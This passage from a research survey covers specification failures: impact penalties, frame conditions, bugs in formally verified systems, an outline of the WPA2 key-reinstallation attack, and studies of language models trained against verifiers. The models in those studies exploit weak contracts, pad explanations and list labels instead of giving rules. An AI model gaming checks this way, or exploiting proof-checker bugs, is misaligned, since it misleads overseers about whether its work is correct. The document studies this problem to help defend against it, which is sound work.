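Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward it could still collect for that goal after action a. The penalty for the action is

λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

where "nothing" means skipping a step. The goals can be random, because breaking equipment makes many unrelated goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have written down. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough.

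The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, so that the agent has no incentive to avoid being switched off. But the basic version failed a test in which the agent could disable an off-switch within two steps. Because the agent could still disable the switch one step later, waiting seemed to barely reduce its ability to stay on. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to stay switched on and the discount factor is 0.996. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is then 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actual shutdown. Simulating inaction for more steps can correct this.

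Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in SafeLife, a much larger grid game in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The agents earned rewards for building or removing certain cells. The rewards ignored fragile green patterns, and the researchers measured how much each agent disturbed them. A single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, produced these results relative to an agent without a penalty:

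| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Agents trained with a simpler penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting value, did less damage in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the last task, where cells change by themselves, these agents usually earned nothing. The auxiliary goal is therefore a clear improvement in a changing environment, although Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels. The penalty also needs a suitable weight, because the agent stopped moving when λ was large.

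*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent runs, which gives a formal guarantee on the rate of violations. What counts as a violation still depends on the scoring functions.

### Where general penalties fail

Doing nothing is a poor baseline when it is dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of a car on a motorway, which will probably crash if the agent stops controlling it. Krakovna and colleagues add that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway.

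Deciding when an agent should undo its own effects is also hard. An agent that goes shopping should close the front door behind it, or the wind may knock over a vase inside. An agent that rescued a vase from a conveyor belt should not put it back. Lindner and colleagues point out that existing baselines either remove the incentive to undo effects in both cases or leave it in both. In a chaotic environment, where any movement eventually changes the weather, nearly every action has a large measured effect, so the penalty can't separate harmless changes from harmful ones.

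The damage that matters may be to other people's abilities rather than the agent's own. A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still reach it, but shorter people can't. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds to the agent's reward the returns that others can expect after the agent has finished. One version gives no credit for leaving others better off than at the start, so that the agent concentrates on avoiding harm. The paper acknowledges that the agent might still do harm and then just enough good to compensate.

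All these penalties bring back the weights that advocates of logic wanted to eliminate. If satisfying the formula gives a reward of 1 and the penalties for delivering a parcel add up to 1.2, the robot gets a higher total reward by staying where it is.

### Planning with the goal held fixed

A planner can avoid this trade-off by treating the goal as compulsory and minimising side effects only among the plans that reach it. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, do this for symbolic planning, where a state is a list of facts and each action adds facts or deletes them. They define three kinds of side effect:

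- A fluent side effect is a change to a fact that the goal didn't ask to change.
- A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but no longer can afterwards.
- A policy side effect occurs when another agent's particular way of reaching a goal stops working, even if a different way remains.

In the paper's main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver wants to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon wants to reach a fountain, but neither can cross oil. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and if it picks the right ones, two of the goals remain achievable.

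To find such plans, the software adds a checking phase after the truck reaches its own goal. For fluent side effects, the planner must check every fact that the goal doesn't mention, with a penalty of 1 for each fact that has changed. The complete plan with the lowest total penalty therefore changes the fewest of these facts. For goal side effects, the planner saves a copy of the final state, lets each animal try to reach its goals from that copy, and adds a penalty for each failure.

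Klassen and colleagues tested the method on ten distinct problems, plus two copies of one problem with irrelevant objects added. Over the ten problems, the totals were:

| What the planner minimised | Changed facts | Blocked plans of others | Blocked goals of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond reaching the goal | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Blocked plans | – | 11 | – |
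| Blocked goals | – | – | 1 |

Minimising the number of facts a plan changed was a poor substitute for protecting others' goals. In the truck problem, it reduced the changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three animal goals. In one floor-painting problem, it reduced them from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Protecting goals directly took more computing time, with planning for the truck problem rising from 0.5 to 38 seconds.

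The designer must now list the goals worth protecting, and Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might do more harm to goals missing from that list. They also consider only what others can do immediately after the plan ends, not while it is running. The method needs a vocabulary that distinguishes a broken vase from an intact one, and hand-written planning models often lack such a vocabulary. Models learned from data may have richer vocabularies, but they may also be inaccurate. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals could become an important problem for future planning systems.

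### Frame conditions in program contracts

Programmers have a more direct way to prevent unlisted changes. A program contract states what a procedure must achieve, but on its own, like a temporal formula, it doesn't rule out other changes. *Software Specification*, a set of course notes, describes two objects, c1 and c2, that each store a number. The contract for the procedure setX requires only that the chosen object end up with the requested value. If a program stores 5 in c1 and then 10 in c2, a verifier can't prove that c1 still contains 5, because the contract allows the second call to change both.

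The remedy is a frame condition, a list of everything that the procedure may change. OpenJML, a tool for checking contracts in Java, assumes that anything missing from the list stays the same. It doesn't let a method write to an unlisted memory location, even if the value there stays the same. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, also has frame specifications. *"And nothing else"* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter) explains that without such a device, contracts become long and hard to revise because they can't simply state that nothing else changes. Frame conditions also take work to write and verify. *Framing the frame problem (new paper)* (Meyer, 2015) calls framing one of the most vexing open problems in verifying object-oriented programs, and proposes software that infers the frame from the rest of the contract.

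A frame condition for the delivery robot might list the robot's position, its battery level and the parcel's position as the only things allowed to change. Breaking the vase would then violate it. So would a throw that damaged the parcel, because the list covers only where the parcel is. If the designer had listed "parcel" instead of "the parcel's position", the damage would be allowed.

A rule that everything unlisted must stay the same is harder to apply in a building than in computer memory. Memory consists of a finite set of named locations, and in an ordinary sequential program they change only when an instruction changes them. In a building, people move furniture and doors blow shut, so the rule would penalize the robot for changes it didn't cause, much as the starting-state baseline does. The robot's own movements also wear the floor and stir up dust. The designer has to permit such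 changes, decide how much wear is acceptable, and find out which changes the robot caused.

Still, if the designer forgets to permit a harmless change, the robot refuses a job or fails a check, so the error is easy to notice, as it is when a formula used in synthesis is too strict. This advantage covers only what the labelling function records, so a vase that no proposition represents remains unprotected.

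### A missing rule and a missing penalty

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of two kinds of omission in a setting where they could calculate the true score exactly. Instead of temporal formulas, they used policy gates, which are lists of rules that allow or block a software agent's action. Each decision depends on up to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. A program can check all 124,416 possible combinations and find every minimal set of features that determines a given decision.

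A language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain the gates' decisions by citing the relevant features. The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation includes. The researchers trained the model for 150 steps against the exact check or against a degraded one, and measured its true score on gates that it had not seen in training. The score began at 0.731. Where two results appear for the same check, they come from separate runs:

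| Check used in training | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| One rule missing from the gate | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Some related features treated as the same | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Random errors, 5% per feature | 0.821 |
| Random errors, 15% per feature | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Random errors, 30% per feature | 0.641 |
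| Correct decision only | 0.714 |
| Recall without precision | 0.692 |
| Cited features are sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 |

The sufficiency check gave full marks to any explanation whose features were enough to determine the decision, even if it also cited irrelevant ones. If three features matter and the model cites them along with five others, recall is 1 and precision is 3/8, for a combined score of about 0.55, but the score on the sufficiency check is still 1. In the first run, the model learned to pad its explanations. Its score on the check reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The check lacked the equivalent of a frame condition, which would require the explanation to cite only the features that matter.

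Removing the most influential rule from one gate changed 10.1 percent of its decisions but did no measurable harm. In tests before training, the gate without that rule preferred the worse of two explanations in 4.2 percent of comparisons, compared with 20.8 percent for the sufficiency check. The damage from an omission therefore depended less on how many decisions it changed than on whether it let the model earn a higher score by doing something worse.

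The check for correct decisions failed in a different way. The model almost always got the decision right, so in 137 of the 150 training steps every attempt earned the same reward and the model learned nothing.

In all ten repeat runs with other software and models, the model's true score was lower with the sufficiency check than with the exact check, and in seven the gap exceeded two standard errors. But the gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and the researchers couldn't explain why it was smaller. The model also kept padding when they tested it on real public policies.

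The result for the missing rule is weaker evidence about agents that act, because the model only had to explain decisions and the omission could not lead it to take a forbidden action. Without its most influential rule, the gate would have given an agent the wrong permission in about one context in ten.

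## Bugs found in formally verified software

Arunkumar and colleagues deliberately removed a rule from their policy gate, whereas bugs in formally verified software show which mistakes people make by accident, because each program has a machine-checked proof that it meets a written specification. Outsiders have tested some of these programs for well over a decade, the longest record for systems proved against specifications.

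The record of bugs in verified software comes from unusually careful projects. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, counts the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert among a few "islands of success". seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof, and CompCert has about 6,000 lines of compiler code and 32,000 lines of proof. Re-verifying seL4 after adding one feature took about a person-year. People who put this much work into a proof have good reason to get the specification right, so their error rate is probably lower than that of a designer who writes a formula for a robot in an afternoon.

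### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which must stay consistent when machines crash and networks lose messages. The rules by which the servers coordinate, called the protocol, are notoriously hard to program correctly. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single one. Chapar stores data under a weaker guarantee, that nobody sees an effect without its cause. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs:

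| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool overlooked a message that the prover had crashed, and reported success |
| Unverified interface code | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely saved the new one |

The bug in IronFleet's specification was that it did not require the server to filter out duplicate requests. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, but the first copy may have arrived. If the request is "add 1 to the counter", a server that carries out both copies adds 2. IronFleet's server did filter out duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines of code, and the altered server still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of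 a simple counter and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value.

IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a bug. They already knew the specification lacked the requirement, and argued that the application running on the server could filter out duplicates. Their only change was a comment in the source code. The specification was exact, but people still disagreed about what the server should do.

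The other specification bug was a case of vacuous satisfaction. In a Chapar test program, one client uploads a photo and then a post announcing it. The test should have checked that anyone who sees the post can also see the photo. Instead, it checked that the post was not empty after already confirming that it said "Uploaded", so the check could never fail. The MIT lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* list gaps in other projects. For example, the specification of the verified file system FSCQ did not match what some users expected from a command for saving data to disk.

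Most of the bugs were in the interface code, which connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The proofs rely on assumptions about how this code behaves. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its interface code sent packets by a method that can lose or duplicate them. In one test, a duplicate of an old update overwrote a newer one, so a client could read a reply but not the request that had prompted it. Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no interface bugs.

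One of the 11 bugs involved code that a tool generated from Verdi's verified part. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, a function that listed the missing entries ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server. The function computed the right list, but the proof did not cover how much memory it needed.

The tool bugs could invalidate the proofs, though they did not crash any servers. The build tool in the table could approve any program, even one containing a plainly false assertion. IronFleet's own distribution triggered this bug because it included a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on startup. The two most serious tool bugs were outside the components that reason about proofs.

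### Why the protocols had no known bugs

Fonseca and colleagues looked for protocol bugs in the three verified systems and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the overall bug counts, because the unverified systems have many more features and users, and because the bugs were found in different ways. The absence of known protocol bugs in the verified systems is still good evidence that verification helped with a task that experienced programmers often get wrong.

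But those 12 were only about 2 percent of the 555 bugs in the sample. About 70 percent were in data storage on individual servers or in management tools, and even a perfect proof of the protocol would not remove them. The verified systems lacked many of these features.

The researchers attribute their result to redundancy. In unverified software, one programming mistake is enough to cause a failure. In a verified component, the mistake survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching fault. If programmers make a certain mistake in 1 project out of 50, and specifications independently fail to rule it out in 1 out of 20, both happen in only 1 project out of 1,000.

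### Random tests of a verified compiler

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote software that generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested produced incorrect code for some valid program.

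One of the 11 was CompCert, whose proof guarantees that the machine code behaves as the source program does. They found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in the front end, the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not yet cover. In one case, CompCert had to evaluate

−1 <= (1 && x)

The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the program should return 1, but the compiled version returned 0. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly in response to these reports.

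Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on a number that one instruction holds in 16 bits. The lowest value that fits is −32,768, but CompCert tried to store −44,432. The developers had left out the limit because they expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject numbers that were out of range. It did, so the missing limit did not lead to a wrong program.

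Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers. In all ten others, they found bugs in the middle part, which rearranges a program to make it faster. They found none there in CompCert, despite using about six years of processor time. The test covered only part of the language, because the generated programs did not use text strings, floating-point numbers or recursion. Still, the contrast is some of the clearest evidence that a proof can remove errors rather than shift them to another part of the software.

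### The Wi-Fi handshake

The 2017 attack on WPA2, the security standard that protected most Wi-Fi connections, shows that a protocol can be vulnerable even when the proofs about its parts are correct. A client, such as a laptop, and an access point exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on an encryption key. The client then encrypts each packet with the key and a packet counter. A 2005 proof showed that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure if no counter value is used twice with the same key.

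The attack, which Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens discovered, makes the client repeat counter values:

1. The access point sends the third message. The client installs the key, sets its counter to zero and sends the fourth message as confirmation.
2. The attacker blocks the confirmation, while the client starts sending encrypted packets.
3. The access point assumes that its message got lost and sends it again.
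4. The client installs the same key a second time and resets the counter to zero.

The encryption combines each message m with a stream of bits k, which depends only on the key and the counter. If the counter repeats, two messages share the same k. Writing ⊕ for the operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, an attacker can calculate

(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

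An attacker who knows or can guess one message can then recover the other, without ever learning the key.

Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) puts the failure down to experts having analysed the handshake and the encryption separately, apparently without examining how they work together. The missing requirement is short. If "install" means installing a particular key, it is

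¬F(install ∧ X F install)

or "the client never installs this key twice". The handshake proof did not establish this, and the encryption proof assumed its main consequence, that counter values do not repeat.

Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* defends the proofs by pointing out that they never covered the behaviour behind the attack, and argues that stating clearly what a proof covers helps others see where to look next. It also warns that researchers are tempted to announce that they have "proved this protocol secure", which leads readers to think a proof covers more than it does. The defence is correct, but Wi-Fi users were relying on the security of the whole connection, which nobody had proved.

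Repairing the standard was also difficult. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a countermeasure, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one, but in 2018 the two researchers found new attacks that bypassed both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first formal model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks. It included repeated messages, the reuse of counter values and a power-saving mode that had seemed irrelevant to security. They used it to prove that a later set of countermeasures keeps the keys secret. This proof came only after people had found the attacks and knew which mechanisms the model had to include.

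### Counts from recent verified code

Recent evidence from cryptography shows a similar distribution of bugs, but with a larger share in the specifications and proofs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries known for formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant, a missing step in a calculation and a wrong definition of multiplication that other proofs relied on. *The Verification Facade* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, counts 16 vulnerabilities across six projects from the same developers.

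Bhargavan (2026), one of the developers, wrote in February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, one of the two libraries. Kobeissi's paper, last revised in June, contradicts this. Bhargavan also describes an older library, HACL*, whose specifications turned out to be wrong twice in the nine years that browsers and operating systems have used it. Bugs were more common in its 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, which make up about 1.3 percent of the code that the project's tools produce.

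Such counts include only the bugs that someone found, so they do not show how many a proof would miss. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) comes closer to measuring this by testing unit proofs against 89 known memory-safety defects in embedded software. A unit proof checks a small piece of a program separately, under stated assumptions and up to a fixed number of loop repetitions. The proofs exposed 66 of the defects. Another 8 would have required higher limits on repetition, and the remaining 15, about one in six, went undetected for other reasons. The proofs missed these 15 even though memory safety is one of the easier properties to specify, since a program should never read or write outside the memory it is allowed to use.

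Full proofs can do better on the same property. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of 105 million random test runs on a program verified in the proof language Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, and the two bugs they found were outside the part the proofs covered. However, a full proof does not protect against a wrong specification, including when a language model writes the code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an encryption routine that passed every proof but encoded messages wrongly at its larger settings.

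### Accidental bugs and deliberate search

These cases give some support to the view that a specification confines errors to a smaller area. In the distributed systems, the interface components were typically only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the specifications, the tools and the interface code, and these automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. In a trained robot, the labelling function corresponds to the interface code, and it is much harder to test if it includes an image classifier.

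Verified software also tends to have unusually clear requirements. A C compiler has a published language standard, and a cipher has a mathematical definition. Nobody has written a comparable standard for delivering a parcel without causing damage, so formulas that specify robot tasks probably contain more bugs than the low number of specification bugs in HACL* would suggest.

A more important difference is that IronFleet's programmers had a purpose in mind besides satisfying the specification. They wrote a filter for duplicate requests even though verification did not require one, so the gap in the specification did no harm. An agent rewarded only for passing verification would have no reason to write the filter. If programs without the filter were simpler and therefore easier to find, training would tend to produce them.

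This undermines the redundancy argument. In the example above, the mistake occurred in 1 project out of 50 and the gap in 1 out of 20, so both occurred in 1 out of 1,000. But if the mistake makes the reward easier to earn, an agent that searches long enough will make it almost every time the specification allows it. The failure rate then rises to nearly 1 in 20.

An experiment by Fonseca and colleagues suggests that this can take little search. Their tool made random changes to IronFleet's code, such as deleting a statement, and checked whether the result still passed verification. Disabling the duplicate filter without failing the check took an average of 18 attempts in one function, 377 in another and 8,015 in a third. The researchers had chosen which functions the tool would change, which narrowed the search. Unlike an agent in training, the tool did not learn from its failures.

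The Wi-Fi attack is a closer parallel to specification gaming than the other bugs are, because people deliberately look for weaknesses in security standards. Even so, the attack came twelve years after the proof. Some gaps are hard to find even for capable, strongly motivated people, particularly when they involve several mechanisms in a standard of more than 3,000 pages.

AI is making this kind of search easier, and people are now finding bugs in the proof checkers themselves. The release notes of Lean (2026) describe a bug in the kernel, the small core program that checks every proof, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to get any statement accepted, although the recommended method for checking proofs from untrusted sources was not affected. Openwall (2026) reports that in the same month someone published a false disproof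 of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and that both Lean's kernel and an independent checker accepted it. Tracing it to a kernel bug took three days. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports similar faults in other widely used proof checkers, some of which accepted proofs that a formula had no solution when it had one. Someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but a model trained to get proofs accepted would be rewarded for finding one.

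Controller synthesis already combines a proof as thorough as CompCert's with an automatic search for any strategy that satisfies the formula. In Majumdar and colleagues' mazes, the search found the same loophole all five times.

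## Language models trained against formal verifiers

Researchers now use a method similar to controller synthesis to train language models to write programs. The model writes a program, a verifier checks it against a contract, and the model earns a reward if the proof succeeds. Unlike IronFleet's programmers, the model has no incentive to make up for gaps in the contract.

### From a contract to a reward

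Most of these experiments use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In a Dafny contract, preconditions (marked "requires") state what the program may assume about its inputs, and postconditions (marked "ensures") state what must be true of its result. For a program that finds the largest number m in a list, the postconditions could be that m is in the list and that no element is larger.

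The model writes the code and usually also loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time the program goes round a loop. Without them, the verifier can't prove what the loop achieves. The verifier turns the code, contract and invariants into logical conditions and passes these to an automatic solver. If the solver proves them all, the program meets its contract on every input that the preconditions allow.

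Training on this result doesn't require people to rate the programs. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training algorithm makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

A model could also earn the reward by altering the contract or by getting the verifier to accept a statement without proof. Software can catch many such attempts by comparing the contract with the original and looking for language features that skip a proof. Tan gave such programs no reward. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes them more heavily. A complete proof of the original contract scores from 2 to 3, and a partial proof that uses neither exploit scores from 0 to 1. A program that alters the contract scores between −1 and 0, and one that skips part of the proof scores at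 most −2. These checks guard against changes to the contract but don't fix any holes in the original.

### Contracts that the wrong program satisfies

Tan trained an open 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming exercises translated into Dafny and held out another 265 for validation. Programs earned a reward of 1 if they verified and 0.1 if they only compiled. The average validation reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430, then fell to 0.539 by step 500, while the reward on the training tasks kept rising to 0.752.

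Because of the partial credit, 0.581 is not exactly the share of programs that verified. If every failed program compiled, the share v satisfies

v + 0.1(1 − v) = 0.581

which gives about 53 percent. If no failed program compiled, the share is 58 percent. Either way, a model that had verified almost nothing could now verify more than half of the tasks.

Tan then read some of the programs. One task, called Cowbell Packing, had a single postcondition:

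ensures result >= 0

The model's program sets the result to 0. This meets the contract for every valid input, and the proof is correct, but the program doesn't solve the exercise.

In another task, the program had to calculate the remaining area of a farm. The task's contract defined a helper function, RemainingFarmArea(a, b), as ab − a − b + 1 and required the program's result to equal the helper's output. The model's program just called the helper function.

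Tan classes both cases as specification hacking, but they do different kinds of harm. The cowbell program gives a wrong answer whenever the right one isn't 0. The farm program gives the answer the contract defines, so it would satisfy a user, but it fails at the training's purpose of teaching the model to work out solutions.

It is unknown how often either problem occurred, because Tan inspected only five validation tasks, whose outputs the software had logged at each checkpoint. On those tasks, the model's programs quickly became short and nearly identical from one checkpoint to the next. Five tasks out of 265 are enough to show that the reward was exploitable, but not to estimate how much of the rise to 0.581 came from exploiting it.

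### Training on better contracts

For the next experiment, Tan started from a wider benchmark of 2,334 Dafny tasks. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each task from 0 to 3 on how faithfully the contract matched the English description, how much of the solution the contract gave away, and how difficult the task was. Tan kept 1,149 tasks, allowing contracts that gave away a little of the solution.

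The filter removed the largest share of tasks from the source of the original exercises, keeping 196 of 677 (29 percent), compared with 58 percent of the rest. This is indirect evidence that poor contracts were common in the first experiment. It doesn't show how common they were, because the filter also removed tasks whose only flaw was being easy, and the ratings came from a single model.

When the model was trained on 919 of the filtered tasks, its average reward on the 230 held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The reward on the training tasks also fell, so the drop wasn't just a result of the model memorising them. The new tasks were harder and came from more sources, so the difference from 0.581 doesn't measure how much the model had gained from loopholes.

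Part of the difficulty comes from comparing attempts within a group. If all attempts at a task earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from it. With a reward only for complete proofs, K independent attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

With eight attempts, this probability is 99 percent when p = 0.5 but 8 percent when p = 0.01. Weak contracts had provided many easy successes to learn from. Tan concludes that filtering made the reward more faithful to the intended task but harder to learn from, and that the choice of training tasks is in effect part of the reward.

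In a third experiment, a model with 30 billion parameters had up to four attempts at each task and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. The share of held-out tasks for which it produced a verified program rose from 5.4 percent to a peak of 32.5 percent and ended at 31.1 percent. Tan warns that the model, the reward and the number of attempts changed together. The model rarely used the error messages to repair a program. In the logged validation runs, 87 of the 90 successful programs passed the verifier on the first attempt.

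Ma and colleagues found a more effective way to deal with scarce successes. Their reward gives partial credit for the share of required logical conditions that a program proves. They count these conditions before the model starts, so it can't raise its share by adding trivial ones. Training a 35-billion-parameter model with this reward raised the share of held-out tasks verified on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, from 66.1 to 93.5 percent. Rewarding only complete proofs raised it to 71.0 percent. On SWE-Proof, whose contracts describe real changes to Python projects, the partial-credit reward raised the share from 56.3 to 100 percent.

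The shortage of successful proofs is therefore a solvable engineering problem. Solving it makes contract quality more important, because a model that can prove nearly everything it is given will also satisfy nearly every weak contract. The median contract is 117 lines long in SWE-Proof and 16 in DafnyBench, so omissions are much easier to miss in SWE-Proof.

### Rules that only list the examples

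A check can also have a flaw that affects every task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a logical rule that explains the labels. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A suitable rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

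The standard checker applies the rule to the same trains and accepts it if every predicted label is correct. It also accepts "train0 goes east", which only repeats the label. To detect such shortcuts, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars, kept their colours and other properties, and checked the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the rule about train0 fails because no train has that name any more.

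The experiment used 1,000 tasks in four tiers of 250. The table shows how many answers passed the standard check but failed after renaming. The last column gives the share of the hardest tasks for which the model found a rule that passed both checks.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
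| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

GPT-5 nano gave a shortcut on 74 percent of the hardest tasks. Some of GPT-5's shortcuts looked like proper rules but were long lists of alternatives, each naming a particular car.

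Helff and colleagues point out that GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it had more time to reason. But it also solved many more tasks. Going from low to high reasoning effort added 59 shortcuts in the hardest tier and about 90 genuine rules. The shortcuts look more like a fallback for tasks the model can't solve than a general tendency to cheat.

Eight models that Helff and colleagues believe had no training on automatically checked rewards took no shortcuts. This comparison is suggestive, but they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and OLMo 3 also took no shortcuts even though it had such training. OLMo 3.1, which had more of it, took 13 shortcuts.

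A controlled experiment gives much better evidence of the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one against the standard checker and the other against the checker with renamed objects. In the first run, scores under both checks rose together until about step 250. The standard score then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

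So the gap in the checker caused the gaming, and one additional requirement removed it. The researchers could add that requirement because they knew that names should make no difference to any rule. Cowbell Packing has no comparable symmetry, and a program that always returns 0 would pass after any renaming.

### Rewards for stronger contracts

Another approach is to train models to write stronger contracts. In these experiments, the model writes a contract for an existing program, so verification shows only that the contract allows everything the program does. The postcondition "ensures true" allows every result, so it always passes but gives no information about what the program does.

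*Clover* (2023) checks whether a program's code, its English description and its formal annotations are consistent. For example, the annotation "the result is at least 0" would not match a description of how to pack cowbells. But *Clover* would miss a misunderstanding that affects all three. It works on a model's finished output, so it doesn't teach the model to write better annotations.

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained models of several sizes to write contracts and found that rewarding verification alone encouraged weak contracts, which left out clauses that were hard to prove. Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for contracts at least as strong as a reference contract. Such a contract must accept every input that the reference accepts, and on those inputs its postconditions must imply the reference's. The Dafny verifier can check both conditions.

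| Model and training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, examples only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| with reward for verification | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| with added reward for strength | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14 billion parameters, examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| with reward for verification | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| with added reward for strength | 85.9% | 55.3% |

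With the verification reward, the smallest model verified nearly three times as many contracts, but few of the additional ones were at least as strong as the reference. The share of its verified contracts that met this standard fell from 54 to 22 percent. The added reward brought it back up to 46 percent.

One of their examples is a program that finds a princess, marked "p", on a square grid and returns (−1, −1) if there isn't one. The model trained on verification alone required only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than the grid's size. The model with the added reward wrote two clauses:

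- If both coordinates are −1, the grid contains no "p".
- If neither coordinate is −1, the position is on the grid and contains a "p".

Yan and colleagues call this contract strictly stronger than the reference. As printed, however, it allows the result (−1, 3), which the reference rules out. Neither clause's condition applies to that result, so both clauses hold vacuously. The new contract is still much better than the one from verification alone, but it shows how easily even specialists can miss an error in two short clauses.

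A reference contract also limits what a model can learn from the reward. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference requires only that the item be in the list if the program returns "true", so a program that always returns "false" would satisfy it. A model trained with a reward like that of Yan and colleagues added a requirement that the program return "true" if the first item matches. The resulting contract was stronger than the reference and earned the full reward, although it still allowed the program to miss matches further down the list.

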